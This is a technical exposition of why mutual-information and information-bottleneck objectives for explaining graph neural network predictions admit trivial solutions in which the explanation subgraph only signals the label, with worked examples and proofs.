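# Trivial solutions in mutual-information objectives for explaining graph neural networks: the signal problem

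## Explaining a graph neural network's prediction with a subgraph

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of objects and the links between them. Chemists use these networks to predict the properties of molecules, and banks use them to find fraud in payment records. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls them "the default model class wherever data carry relational structure". Like other deep networks, they output a prediction without an explanation. Much research since 2019 has tried to explain these predictions by picking out a small part of the input graph, called the explanation subgraph, and presenting it as the basis for the prediction.

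Many of these methods use a criterion from information theory, choosing a small subgraph that shares as much information as possible with the label. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) proved in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that this criterion has trivial solutions for a broad class of tasks. A subgraph can satisfy it perfectly by signalling the graph's label while revealing nothing else about the graph.

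### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge links two nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node also has a list of numbers, called its features. For an atom, this list usually encodes the element, with a 1 in the position for that element and a 0 in every other position. The adjacency matrix A represents the edges as a square table, with a 1 where the row's node and the column's node are linked and a 0 everywhere else.

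The network makes its prediction by message passing, which *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks into three steps. First, the network computes a message for each edge from the numbers currently held at its two ends. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbours, typically by adding or averaging them. Finally, the node combines that aggregate with its own numbers to get new ones. For example, a node might hold 1 and have two neighbours holding 2 and 4. If each message is a copy of the neighbour's number and the other two steps are addition, the node's new number is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. A real network uses adjustable weights and nonlinear functions in these steps, and training sets the weights.

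Each layer performs one round of message passing. After one layer, a node's numbers depend on its direct neighbours, and after three layers they depend on everything within three edges of it and nothing farther away.

In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node from that node's final numbers. Ying and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary social network, where the model predicts that someone will take up basketball because many friends in one part of their circle enjoy ball games. In graph classification, the network predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. It first combines the numbers at all the nodes into a single list with a sum, mean or maximum, called a readout. A final layer then converts that list into a probability for each class. The order in which the nodes are numbered doesn't affect any of these readouts.

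A node's prediction depends only on the part of the graph around it, so Huang and colleagues treat that part as the input graph and use the same definitions for both tasks. Below, G is the input graph, Y is its label, and f is the trained model.

### Choosing edges with a mask

An explainer is a procedure that selects the explanation subgraph G' from G. Most explainers use a mask M, a matrix of the same shape as the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every edge to keep and a 0 for every edge to drop. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry gives the adjacency matrix of G'. Some methods also mask node features, but the trivial solutions concern the choice of edges, so the features can stay unchanged here.

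Even a molecule with only 30 bonds has 2³⁰ subsets of bonds, about a billion, so trying every mask is impractical. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, relaxes the problem by giving each edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. It runs the trained model on the graph with its edges weakened accordingly and measures how well the output still supports the label. Gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, then adjusts the weights step by step to improve this score, while a penalty on the sum of the weights pushes the mask towards few edges. Finally, the method removes the edges with low weights and returns what remains.

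GNNExplainer repeats its optimisation for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a second neural network, PGExplainer, on many graphs. PGExplainer assigns a weight to each edge using the numbers that the graph neural network being explained computed for the edge's two nodes. Once trained, it can explain a new graph without further optimisation.

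GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are post-hoc methods, meaning that they explain a trained model that stays fixed. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with self-explanatory models, more often called self-explainable networks, which build the explanation into the prediction. In these networks, an extractor picks a subgraph, a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph, and the two train together. If the classifier never receives the rest of the graph, the subgraph should contain whatever the prediction depends on. However, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such networks can predict as well as possible while producing explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels.

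A subgraph's reader is whatever predicts a label from it. For a post-hoc explainer that tests subgraphs on the model, the reader is the model f itself, whose weights were trained on whole graphs and stay fixed. In a self-explainable network, the reader is a classifier that adapts to the subgraphs the extractor produces. Mutual information involves a third, ideal reader, which is defined precisely below.

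Researchers often test explainers on datasets where a motif, a small pattern of nodes and edges, determines each graph's label, because they then know in advance which edges an explainer should find. Luo and colleagues built BA-2motifs for this purpose. It consists of random graphs, each with either a "house" or a five-node cycle attached as the motif. The version in PyTorch Geometric, *torch_geometric.datasets.BA2MotifDataset*, has 1,000 graphs, half with each motif.

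The name MUTAG refers to two datasets of real molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. The original has 188 nitro compounds, according to *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025). Luo and colleagues use the name for a set of 4,337 molecules, which *MAGE* (2024) lists as Mutagenicity. They treat the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂ as the motifs of the mutagenic class in this larger set. The non-mutagenic class has no motif of its own, and carbon rings occur in both classes.

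### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47.

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once B is known. Suppose A is a fair coin flip and B is a report of it that is right 90% of the time, whichever way the coin fell. After the report, one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so H(A|B) = 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference that B has made:

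I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

The mutual information between the coin and the report is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The measure is symmetric, so knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount.

Mutual information is defined for a joint distribution, so a single subgraph has no mutual information with a label. It is a property of the explainer's behaviour over all the graphs it might receive. It also does not depend on how B encodes A. If the reporter were wrong 90% of the time, I(A;B) would still be 0.53 bits, because a reader who knew this could reverse each report. For subgraphs and labels, this ideal reader is a decoder that knows exactly how often each subgraph goes with each label and makes the best possible use of that knowledge.

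Cross-entropy scores a particular predictor. It is the average of −log₂ q, in bits, where q is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. A predictor that always gives the correct label probability 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits. A predictor that trusts the contrary reporter, always putting 0.9 on whatever he reports, has a cross-entropy of about 3 bits, far worse than the 1 bit it would get by ignoring him and giving each label probability 0.5. His reports contain information about the label, but this predictor cannot use it. Training a classifier consists largely of lowering its cross-entropy on examples with known labels.

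Three random variables form a Markov chain, written A ↔ B ↔ C, if A provides no further information about C once B is known. For example, let A be a fair coin flip, B a 90%-accurate copy of A, and C a 90%-accurate copy of B made without looking at A. Then C agrees with A in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, but someone who already knows B can't guess C any better by learning A.

The data processing inequality states that I(A;C) can never exceed I(A;B) along such a chain, so processing can lose information about the source but cannot create any. In the example, I(A;C) is 0.32 bits and I(A;B) is 0.53 bits. An explainer computes G' from G, possibly with some random choices of its own, so Y ↔ G ↔ G' is also a Markov chain, and G' can carry no more information about the label than the whole graph does. The inequality does allow a very small G' to carry all of that information.

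### Keeping what predicts the label

The information bottleneck uses these quantities to summarise data by keeping what predicts the label and discarding the rest. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020) applied this principle to graphs in *Graph Information Bottleneck*. They call a representation good if it is sufficient, meaning it retains the information needed for the prediction, and minimal, meaning it retains no more than that. They wanted networks that withstand malicious changes to a graph's edges and features, and their representations were numbers inside the network.

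Explanation methods apply the rule to a subgraph by looking for a G' with high I(G';Y) and low I(G;G'). These criteria seem to capture what people want from an explanation, which is everything relevant and no clutter, but people also expect a subgraph offered as a reason to look like evidence. Nobody expects this of a list of numbers inside a network, so a representation that encodes only the label is excellent for a classifier.

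### A house, a cycle and two irrelevant edges

A small invented example illustrates the difference. Graphs come in two equally likely classes, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Graphs in the first class contain a house, which is a square with a two-edge roof and has 6 edges, while graphs in the second contain a five-node cycle, which has 5. In both classes, the motif is equally likely to be at any of 8 positions. Every graph also contains the same two irrelevant edges, a and b, which can be told apart by, for example, the features of their end nodes. Since both edges occur in every graph, their presence in G gives no information about its class. The rest of the graph never varies, and the model f classifies every graph correctly, so its prediction always equals the true label.

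One explainer for this model returns the motif. A second also detects which motif the graph contains, but returns only a single irrelevant edge, edge a for a house and edge b for a cycle.

| Class | Motif in the graph | Good explanation | Trivial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 6 edges, at one of 8 positions | the house | edge a |
| Cycle | 5 edges, at one of 8 positions | the cycle | edge b |

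Edge a is a poor explanation for a prediction because it also appears in every graph of the opposite class, and the model would have made the same prediction without the explainer. Yet anyone who compared enough of these single-edge explanations with the true labels would notice the pattern and could then identify the class from the edge alone, without error. The motif also identifies the class without error, and it shows what distinguishes one class from the other. A measure of information might still rank the single edge above the motif.

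## The mutual-information objective and the losses used in its place

GNNExplainer defined an important subgraph as one that has high mutual information with the model's prediction, and many later methods kept that definition. In practice, they minimise substitute losses that are easier to compute, and whether a subgraph like edge a scores well depends on which loss is used.

### From mutual information to the model's uncertainty

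Leaving node features aside, Ying and colleagues look for the small subgraph G' that maximises

I(Y;G') = H(Y) − H(Y|G').

Y here is the model's prediction, not the true label. The two coincide in the house-and-cycle example, because that model makes no mistakes. The choice of subgraph does not affect H(Y), so maximising the mutual information amounts to minimising H(Y|G'). For a candidate subgraph g, Ying and colleagues write this term as

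−Σ p_f(y|g) log p_f(y|g),

where p_f(y|g) is the probability that f gives to class y when it receives g instead of the whole graph, and the sum runs over the classes.

This formula measures the model's uncertainty on one subgraph. Conditional entropy is an average over a population of graphs:

H(Y|G') = Σ p(g) H(Y|G' = g).

In this average, p(g) is how often the explainer returns g, and H(Y|G' = g) is the uncertainty about the label among the graphs for which it returns g. This uncertainty is computed from how often each label occurs among those graphs, not from the probabilities f outputs when run on g alone, although the notation makes the two quantities look alike. Every graph for which the trivial explainer returns edge a contains a house, so H(Y|G' = a) is 0 bits. But f might output 0.5 for each class when run on edge a alone, an uncertainty of 1 bit.

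### Confidence in the wrong class

A subgraph can also make the model confident in a different class from the one it predicts on the whole graph. Suppose f gives two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on the whole graph, (0.8, 0.2) on subgraph A and (0.01, 0.99) on subgraph B. Only A preserves the predicted class, but the output's entropy is 0.72 bits on A and 0.08 bits on B, so minimising entropy selects B.

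Ying and colleagues write that the subgraph with the least uncertainty in effect "maximizes probability of ŷ", the predicted class. That holds only if the model's confidence stays with that class. Treating the formula as a score for a single graph can also produce a negative value, which mutual information can never have. If H(Y) is the model's entropy on the whole graph, 0.47 bits, then A's score is 0.47 − 0.72 = −0.25 bits.

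Cross-entropy to the predicted class, −log₂ p_f(ŷ|g), avoids the reversal. It is 0.32 bits for A and 6.64 bits for B, so A has a much lower loss. Ying and colleagues offer this version for users who want to know why the model predicts a certain class, and it is the one they optimise with gradient descent.

Conditional entropy and the negative log-probability of the predicted class are still easy to confuse. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He and Mishne (2025) conclude that, for a one-layer linear network, the subgraph with the highest mutual information keeps exactly the edges that push the model's score towards the predicted class. Their proof writes the term to minimise as a conditional entropy but evaluates the negative log-probability of the predicted class. The result would fail for conditional entropy, since a subgraph containing only edges that push the score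 strongly in the opposite direction can leave the model just as certain.

### What GNNExplainer and PGExplainer minimise

In most implementations, according to He and Mishne, GNNExplainer's loss has three parts. If w is the list of edge weights and G_w is the graph with its edges weakened accordingly, the loss is

−log p_f(ŷ|G_w) + λ₁ Σ w_e + λ₂ × (average of h(w_e)),

where h(w) = −w log w − (1−w) log(1−w). The second part is the size penalty. The third is an entropy too, but it has nothing to do with uncertainty about the label. It is highest for an edge with weight 0.5 and zero for an edge with weight 0 or 1, so it pushes the mask towards a definite choice.

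Ying and colleagues began with a random subgraph that includes each edge e independently with probability w_e, and wanted to minimise the model's average entropy over such subgraphs. They approximated this average by the entropy from a single run of the model on the weighted graph G_w, citing Jensen's inequality, which requires the entropy to be a convex function of the weights. Even if it were convex, the single run would give a lower bound on the average, not the upper bound the paper describes. They acknowledge that neural networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption, and rely on the finding that the method still often produces good explanations.

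PGExplainer starts from the same mutual information and the same independent edges, but Luo and colleagues do sample subgraphs. The explainer network outputs a number ω for each edge. The method then draws ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives the edge the weight

σ((log ε − log(1−ε) + ω)/τ),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the temperature τ is near zero, almost every draw is close to 0 or 1, and ω sets the odds. Higher temperatures give intermediate weights, which make gradient descent easier. Luo and colleagues lower τ from 5 to 2 during training, so their sampled subgraphs are really graphs with weakened edges.

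Their loss, −Σ p_f(y|G) log p_f(y|g), also compares the model's output on the sample with its full output on the original graph, whereas GNNExplainer's considers only the predicted class. The table adds this loss to the example, along with a subgraph C that makes the model more confident than it was on the whole graph. All scores are in bits, before any penalties.

| Input to the model | Output | Model's entropy | Cross-entropy to predicted class | Cross-entropy to full output |
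|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Subgraph A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Subgraph B | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.08 | 6.64 | 5.98 |
| Subgraph C | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

GNNExplainer's loss favours whichever subgraph makes the prediction most confident, so it is lowest for C. PGExplainer's loss is lowest for the whole graph because it favours subgraphs that reproduce the model's original output, including its uncertainty.

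### Returning the whole graph

Maximising mutual information with the label has a trivial solution. By the data processing inequality, I(G';Y) can never exceed I(G;Y), and an explainer reaches that limit by returning all of G. So unless the objective penalises size or rewards compression, the whole graph is optimal for every dataset, though it is useless as an explanation. Small subgraphs can also reach the limit, as the house and the cycle do in the running example.

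Without its penalties, PGExplainer's loss is also minimized by the whole graph, because cross-entropy to a target distribution is lowest when the output equals the target, and the whole graph guarantees this. GNNExplainer's loss is different because some edges may count against the predicted class, and removing them can raise that class's probability, as in subgraph C. He and Mishne prove a version of this for two-class problems. If increasing an edge's weight always raises the model's score for the predicted class, the edge's best weight is 1, and if it always lowers the score, the best weight is 0. In their experiments, few edges' effects changed direction between weight 0 and weight 1 in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, so the rule describes graph classification much less well.

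The penalties therefore strongly affect which explanation has the lower loss. Ying and colleagues set the size weight λ₁ to 0.005. With natural logarithms, A's cross-entropy to the predicted class is about 0.12 higher than the whole graph's. If the size penalty counts each edge once and the mask-entropy penalty is zero, A has the lower total loss only if it has at least 24 fewer edges than the whole graph. For a molecule with 20 bonds, the whole graph would therefore have the lower loss.

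Luo and colleagues used a size weight of 0.05 and an entropy weight of 1.0, but found that PGExplainer performed competitively with no penalties on every dataset except BA-Community, a synthetic node-classification benchmark. This is not very surprising, because they scored explainers by whether motif edges ranked above other edges, and a mask can rank the edges correctly while giving all of them high weights.

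### Penalising information about the input

The graph information bottleneck, or GIB, discourages the whole graph by penalising information about the input. Where Wu and colleagues compressed a network's internal representation, Yu, Xu and colleagues, in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, compressed the graph to a subgraph. Huang and colleagues add a size limit and write the objective as

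minimise I(G;G') − α I(G';Y), subject to E|G'| ≤ γ.

E|G'| is the average number of edges in the explanation, so some explanations can have more than γ edges if others have fewer. A larger α puts more weight on predicting the label. Both terms are true mutual informations and are not replaced by quantities computed for a single subgraph.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, argue for limiting information instead of size. The chemical groups that make a molecule poorly soluble range from a single chlorine atom to C₁₀H₉, so no single size limit suits all of them.

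The compression term, however, penalises variety across explanations rather than the size of each one. If the explainer makes no random choices, G fully determines G', and I(G;G') equals H(G'), the entropy of the explainer's outputs. The term would be zero for an explainer that returned the same hundred edges for every graph, but 3 bits for one that returned a single edge, which depended on the graph and was equally likely to be any of eight. As Miao and colleagues point out, the term still tends to favour small subgraphs, because there are fewer of them to choose from.

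### Estimating the compression term

Computing I(G;G') exactly requires the probability of every subgraph the explainer might return. Yu and colleagues estimate it with a second network T, which scores pairs of graphs and subgraphs, using the inequality

I(G;G') ≥ E[T(G,G')] − log E[exp T(G,G̃')].

The first average is over graphs paired with their own subgraphs, and the second is over graphs paired with subgraphs G̃' from other graphs. The better T distinguishes the two kinds of pairs, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. Training alternates between improving T and changing the subgraphs to lower the estimate. A poorly trained T gives too low an estimate, which can make an explainer appear to compress well. Yu and colleagues also needed a separate loss that encourages connected subgraphs, and report that training became unstable without it.

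Miao and colleagues use an upper bound instead. Their method, GSAT (short for Graph Stochastic Attention), gives each edge a probability p of staying in the graph and then keeps or drops edges at random. The bound is

I(G;G') ≤ E[KL(P(G'|G) ‖ Q(G'))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) under P, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. P(G'|G) is the explainer's distribution over subgraphs of G, and Q is a reference distribution, or prior, that the designer chooses without looking at G. The inequality holds for any Q, and the gap between its two sides is the divergence between Q and the explainer's overall distribution of subgraphs.

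GSAT's prior includes every edge with the same probability r, which is 0.7 by default. The bound then reduces to a sum over edges of

p log(p/r) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−r)),

plus a constant that training cannot change. An edge costs nothing at p = 0.7. Keeping it for certain costs 0.51 bits, and dropping it for certain costs 1.74 bits. Edges that don't help the prediction drift towards 0.7, while useful edges can repay the cost of moving towards 1. GSAT ranks edges by p and presents the highest as the explanation.

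Random dropping seems to matter in practice. Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset where only the motif determines a graph's label, but the background correlates with the label in the training set. They measured how often a motif edge ranked above a non-motif edge. In the version with the weakest correlation, this rate fell from about 80% to 60% when they replaced random dropping with fixed edge weights.

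But the bound can be far above the quantity it replaces. In the running example, the trivial explainer returns one of two edges equally often, so I(G;G') is 1 bit. If the graph has 20 edges, keeping one and dropping the other 19, all with certainty, makes GSAT's edge terms add up to 33.5 bits. A solution can therefore have a small penalty under GIB but a large one under the loss that replaces it.

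### Three readers of a subgraph

The other term, I(G';Y), depends on who reads the subgraph. Let q be any reader that turns a subgraph into class probabilities. Miao and colleagues' derivation implies that its average cross-entropy is

H(Y|G') + E[KL(P(Y|G') ‖ q(Y|G'))].

The first part of the cross-entropy is the uncertainty about Y that no predictor can remove using G'. The second is the extra loss from q's errors, measured by how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies P(Y|G'). Because the second part is never negative, subtracting q's cross-entropy from H(Y) gives a lower bound on I(G';Y).

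The ideal decoder uses the true frequencies, so its penalty is zero and the bound is exact. GIB assumes this decoder, which decodes edges a and b correctly.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer use the model f, which stays fixed, to predict the label from the explanation subgraph. It therefore cannot learn to infer the label from the explainer's choice of edge. If f outputs (0.5, 0.5) on each edge alone, its cross-entropy is 1 bit, no better than guessing. The earlier papers used f largely for convenience, and whether this also solves the signal problem is a separate question. Because f was trained on whole graphs, it can also miss information that a subgraph contains.

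A lower loss under this reader does not guarantee a better explanation either. On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, Miao and colleagues found that PGExplainer selected good explanations in its first 5 to 10 passes through the data, while its loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations substantially worse. They attribute this to overfitting: the explainer finds edges that separate the training labels but have no real connection to them.

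Yu and colleagues and GSAT instead train a classifier together with the explainer. At first this classifier can infer no more from edges a and b than f can, but it is trained on the explainer's choices alongside the correct labels, so it can learn any pattern that links them. If the explainer begins to use edge a for houses, the classifier can learn to predict "house" from edge a, bringing its cross-entropy close to that of the ideal decoder. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* that most studies of interpretable graph learning train an edge scorer and a classifier together in this way. They maximise mutual information with the label under a limit on size or information.

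## Why a subgraph that only signals the label is optimal

GIB assumes an ideal decoder, which can identify the class from edge a as reliably as from a whole house. GIB also penalises every bit of information a subgraph reveals about the graph, and the single edge reveals much less than the house, so the edge scores better. Huang and colleagues proved this for a broad class of tasks, and a small change to their proof extends the result, in a weaker form, to all tasks.

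### The example in bits

Because H(Y) is fixed, minimising GIB's I(G;G') − αI(G';Y) is the same as minimising

I(G;G') + αH(Y|G').

Huang and colleagues prove their theorem for this second form. They give no numerical example, but both terms are easy to calculate for the house-and-cycle graphs. All the explainers are deterministic, so I(G;G') is the entropy of the output. That is 1 bit for the trivial explainer and 4 bits for the motif explainer, which has 16 equally likely outputs (two motifs at eight positions each). An explainer that always returns an empty subgraph gives no information about the graph and leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the label. With α = 2, the totals are as follows, and lower is better.

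| Explanation | Information about the graph | Uncertainty left about the label | Total at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge a or edge b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty subgraph | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Motif | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Whole graph | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The motif does no better than the whole graph, because nothing else in these graphs varies and the motif and its position therefore determine everything. It also does worse than the empty subgraph. A larger α can fix that, since the empty subgraph's total is α, which exceeds the motif's total once α is above 4. But α doesn't affect the gap between the motif and the single edge. Both leave no uncertainty about the label, so the term that α multiplies is zero for both, and the motif is always 3 bits worse. Those 3 bits are the motif's position, which is what a user wants from an explanation that points to part of a graph.

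A size limit does not help either, because the motif averages 5.5 edges and the signal has only one. An explainer that returned edge a for a house and nothing for a cycle would average just half an edge and still identify every label.

The motif carries 4 bits because the explanation is an edge mask, which records the motif's position as well as its type. If G' were recorded only as "a house" or "a cycle", the motif would carry 1 bit, the same as the signal.

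### Statistically degraded tasks

The theorem of Huang and colleagues applies to tasks they call statistically degraded. A task is statistically degraded if there is a function h that assigns one of the labels to each graph and satisfies the Markov chain

G ↔ h(G) ↔ Y.

Once h(G) is known, the rest of the graph provides no further information about Y. Statisticians call such an h(G) a sufficient statistic.

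Every deterministic task qualifies, because h(G) can be the label itself. This includes the usual post-hoc setting, where Y is the class a fixed model predicts, since the model always predicts the same class for the same graph. Some noisy tasks also qualify. If we flip each label in the house-and-cycle dataset with probability 10%, the graph no longer determines the label, but the type of motif still provides all the information the graph contains about it.

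Huang and colleagues say that h(G) is also the optimal classifier for such a task. This is true when labels are deterministic, but not in general. If the positive class has probability 0.6 for some graphs and 0.9 for the others, the best classifier always predicts "positive", while h(G) must differ between the two groups.

Their Theorem 1 states that, for any statistically degraded task and any α > 0, some explainer minimises the objective and also satisfies

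G' ↔ h(G) ↔ G.

Someone who already knows h(G) therefore learns nothing more about the graph from this optimal explanation. When the labels are deterministic, h(G) is the label, so a user who has seen the prediction learns nothing more about the graph from the explanation.

### Resampling the explanation

The proof begins with an optimal explainer, whose output is G\*, and builds a second explainer from it. The second one computes h(G) and ignores everything else about the graph. It then draws a subgraph G' at random, using the frequencies with which G\* occurs among graphs that have the same value of h:

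P(G'|h(G)) = P(G\*|h(G)).

The same construction works on the motif explainer, even though that explainer is not optimal. Given a graph with a house, the second explainer uses only the class, "house", and returns a house at one of the eight positions, chosen at random. Seven times out of eight, the input has no house at that position. The proof allows this because it does not require G' to lie inside G, a gap discussed below.

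The first step is to show that the compression term has not risen:

I(G';G) ≤ I(G';h(G)) = I(G\*;h(G)) ≤ I(G\*;G).

1. The second explainer draws G' using h(G) alone, so G ↔ h(G) ↔ G' is a Markov chain. By the data processing inequality, G' can't carry more information about G than about h(G).
2. By construction, G' and G\* occur equally often with each value of h(G), so they carry the same information about it.
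3. Since h(G) is computed from G, the chain G\* ↔ G ↔ h(G) also holds, and the data processing inequality gives the last step.

For the motif explainer, the four quantities are 1, 1, 1 and 4 bits. Huang and colleagues state the general version as a lemma, the modified data processing inequality. If A ↔ B ↔ C is a Markov chain, and A' is drawn from C alone with P(A'|C) = P(A|C), then I(A';B) ≤ I(A;B). The lemma is printed with a strict inequality, but the proof only establishes ≤, and the two sides are equal when, for example, A is constant.

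The second step is to show that prediction has not changed, and this is where the proof needs the task to be statistically degraded. Because Y depends on G only through h(G), the probability of seeing label y together with subgraph g is

Σ P(h) P(y|h) P(g|h),

summed over the values of h. This holds for G\* and for G', and every factor is the same for both. The two explanations therefore have the same joint distribution with the label, and H(Y|G') = H(Y|G\*).

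The second explainer's total is thus no higher than the first's. The first was optimal, so the second is too, and it uses nothing about the graph except h(G). The printed proof omits the size limit, but resampling still satisfies it because each subgraph occurs as often overall as before, so the average number of edges stays the same.

The optimal signal need not be reliable. On the dataset with 10% of its labels flipped, again with α = 2, an explainer that always returns the edge for the correct motif has a total of 1 + 2 × 0.47 = 1.94 bits. If it returns the wrong edge 5% of the time, the total falls to 1.88, because the compression term falls by more than the prediction term rises. Both totals are below the motif's, which is 4.94.

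### Signalling probabilities instead of labels

Huang and colleagues give an example of a task that falls outside the theorem. Its two input bits, X₁ and X₂, are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label Y equals X₁ with probability p and X₂ otherwise. They report that none of the 16 functions from two bits to one makes the task statistically degraded.

The reason is visible in the probability that Y = 1, which is different for different inputs:

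| X₁ | X₂ | Probability that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| 1 | 0 | p |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, this column has at least three different values. A function h with only two values must therefore give the same value to two inputs with different probabilities, and knowing which of the two occurred would still help predict Y.

So the obstacle is the requirement that h return a label, which the proof never uses. The proof needs only that h(G) is computed from G and that G ↔ h(G) ↔ Y holds. Both conditions hold for every task if h(G) is P(Y|G), the list of class probabilities given the graph, because once those probabilities are known, the graph gives no further information about the label. The same proof therefore shows that every task has an optimal explanation that depends on the graph only through its class probabilities, though Huang and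 colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

Suppose molecules come in three kinds, whose probabilities of causing mutations are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. An explainer could assign a different irrelevant bond to each kind and return the one for the molecule's kind. The ideal decoder would recover the probability exactly from that bond, but the user would learn nothing about the chemistry.

The same fact holds for the information bottleneck in general, outside graphs. Xu and Zheng (2025), in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*, use the same resampling construction to prove it for variables with finitely many values. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, extends it to much more general variables and finds the exact saving. In the notation used here, resampling lowers the compression term by

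I(G;G'|h(G)),

which is the information the original explanation gives about the graph to someone who already knows h(G). For the motif explainer this is the 3 bits of position. It follows that an explainer for which this quantity is above zero cannot be optimal, since resampling would improve it. Theorem 1 says that at least one optimal explanation is a signal of this kind. Armstrong's result says that all of them are.

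A version of this was already visible in the paper that introduced the bottleneck. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, derived a formula for the optimal way to assign a compressed representation t to an input x:

P(t|x) ∝ P(t) exp(−β KL(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|t))).

Here β plays the role of α. The input appears on the right-hand side only through P(Y|x), so two inputs with the same class probabilities get the same distribution over representations, however different they are otherwise. This was the purpose of the method for Tishby and colleagues, who wanted, for instance, to compress a speech recording while keeping what matters for the transcript.

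The extension to all tasks is weak when no two graphs have the same class probabilities, because P(Y|G) then identifies the graph, and an explanation that depends on G only through P(Y|G) can still depend on everything in it. This happens in the two-bit example with p = 0.7, where all four inputs have different probabilities. With p = 0.5, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) have the same probability, and an optimal representation has to treat them alike.

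Even where the extension rules nothing out, GIB does not favour meaningful explanations. Mutual information does not depend on the code linking subgraphs to meanings, so swapping the meanings of an explainer's subgraphs leaves both terms unchanged. Only the size limit could then distinguish an arbitrary code from genuine reasons.

### What the weight α changes

Deterministic labels allow a more complete answer, because the objective then separates into parts that can be minimised one by one. An explanation's information about the graph consists of its information about the label and whatever else it reveals:

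I(G;G') = I(G';Y) + I(G;G'|Y).

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, bases a training objective on this identity, which holds whenever G' is computed from G. Replacing I(G';Y) with H(Y) − H(Y|G') and adding αH(Y|G') to both sides gives

I(G;G') + αH(Y|G') = H(Y) + (α − 1)H(Y|G') + I(G;G'|Y).

Huang and colleagues do not write the objective in this form, but this form makes the role of α much clearer. The first term on the right is fixed, the second is the uncertainty left about the label, and the third is the information about the graph beyond the label. At α = 2, the total is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 bits for the motif, 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 bit for the single edge, and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits for the empty subgraph.

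If α is above 1, neither of the last two terms can be negative, so the total is at least H(Y). It equals H(Y) only if both terms are zero, which means the explanation determines the label and contains no other information about the graph. If the size limit allows at least one such explanation, every optimal explanation is a pure label signal.

If α is below 1, uncertainty about the label lowers the total. The minimum is αH(Y), and only an explanation that carries no information about the graph reaches it, such as the empty subgraph or a fixed set of edges that the explainer returns every time. At α = 1, the uncertainty term vanishes and many explanations tie. In the running example, the single edge, the empty subgraph, and an explainer that tosses a coin to choose between them all have a total of 1 bit.

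The third term does not contain α, so no choice of α can make up for the motif's 3 extra bits. A motif can be optimal only if it signals nothing but the label. This would happen if every house and every cycle occurred at the same place, because the motif's position would then reveal nothing. Even then, the motif would only tie with edge a at 1 bit, so GIB would not favor it over the edge.

When the graph does not fully determine the label, the identity still holds, but the last two terms cannot both be zero. Any subgraph computed from the graph leaves at least as much uncertainty about the label as the graph does.

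Fischer treats the pure label signal as a goal. He hypothesises that classifiers are overconfident and vulnerable to small malicious changes in their inputs partly because they retain too much information about their training data. He therefore wants a representation Z of the input X that satisfies I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y), where Y is the label. When the input determines the label, all three quantities equal H(Y), and the trivial explainer meets the condition exactly.

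### Copies of the label at every trade-off

Six years before the theorem on graphs, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, described the same problem for representations of any kind. They write the objective as maximising

I(Y;T) − βI(X;T),

where X is the input, T is the representation and β corresponds to 1/α. If Y is a function of X, a copy of Y is optimal for every β from 0 to 1. Their proof takes two steps. By the data processing inequality, T has at least as much information about X as about Y, so the objective is at most (1 − β)I(Y;T). That in turn is at most (1 − β)H(Y), and a copy of the label reaches this value.

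At β = 0, compression has no weight, so the motif, the whole graph and anything else that predicts the label perfectly score as well as the copy. For any positive β, the copy scores better than they do. Above β = 1, which corresponds to α below 1, constant representations are optimal.

Kolchinsky and colleagues think deterministic labels are the norm in classification. Often each input has only one correct class. Even when it doesn't, most training sets contain each input just once, with one label, so the label is a function of the input within the training data. Exceptions include datasets where people disagree about an input's label.

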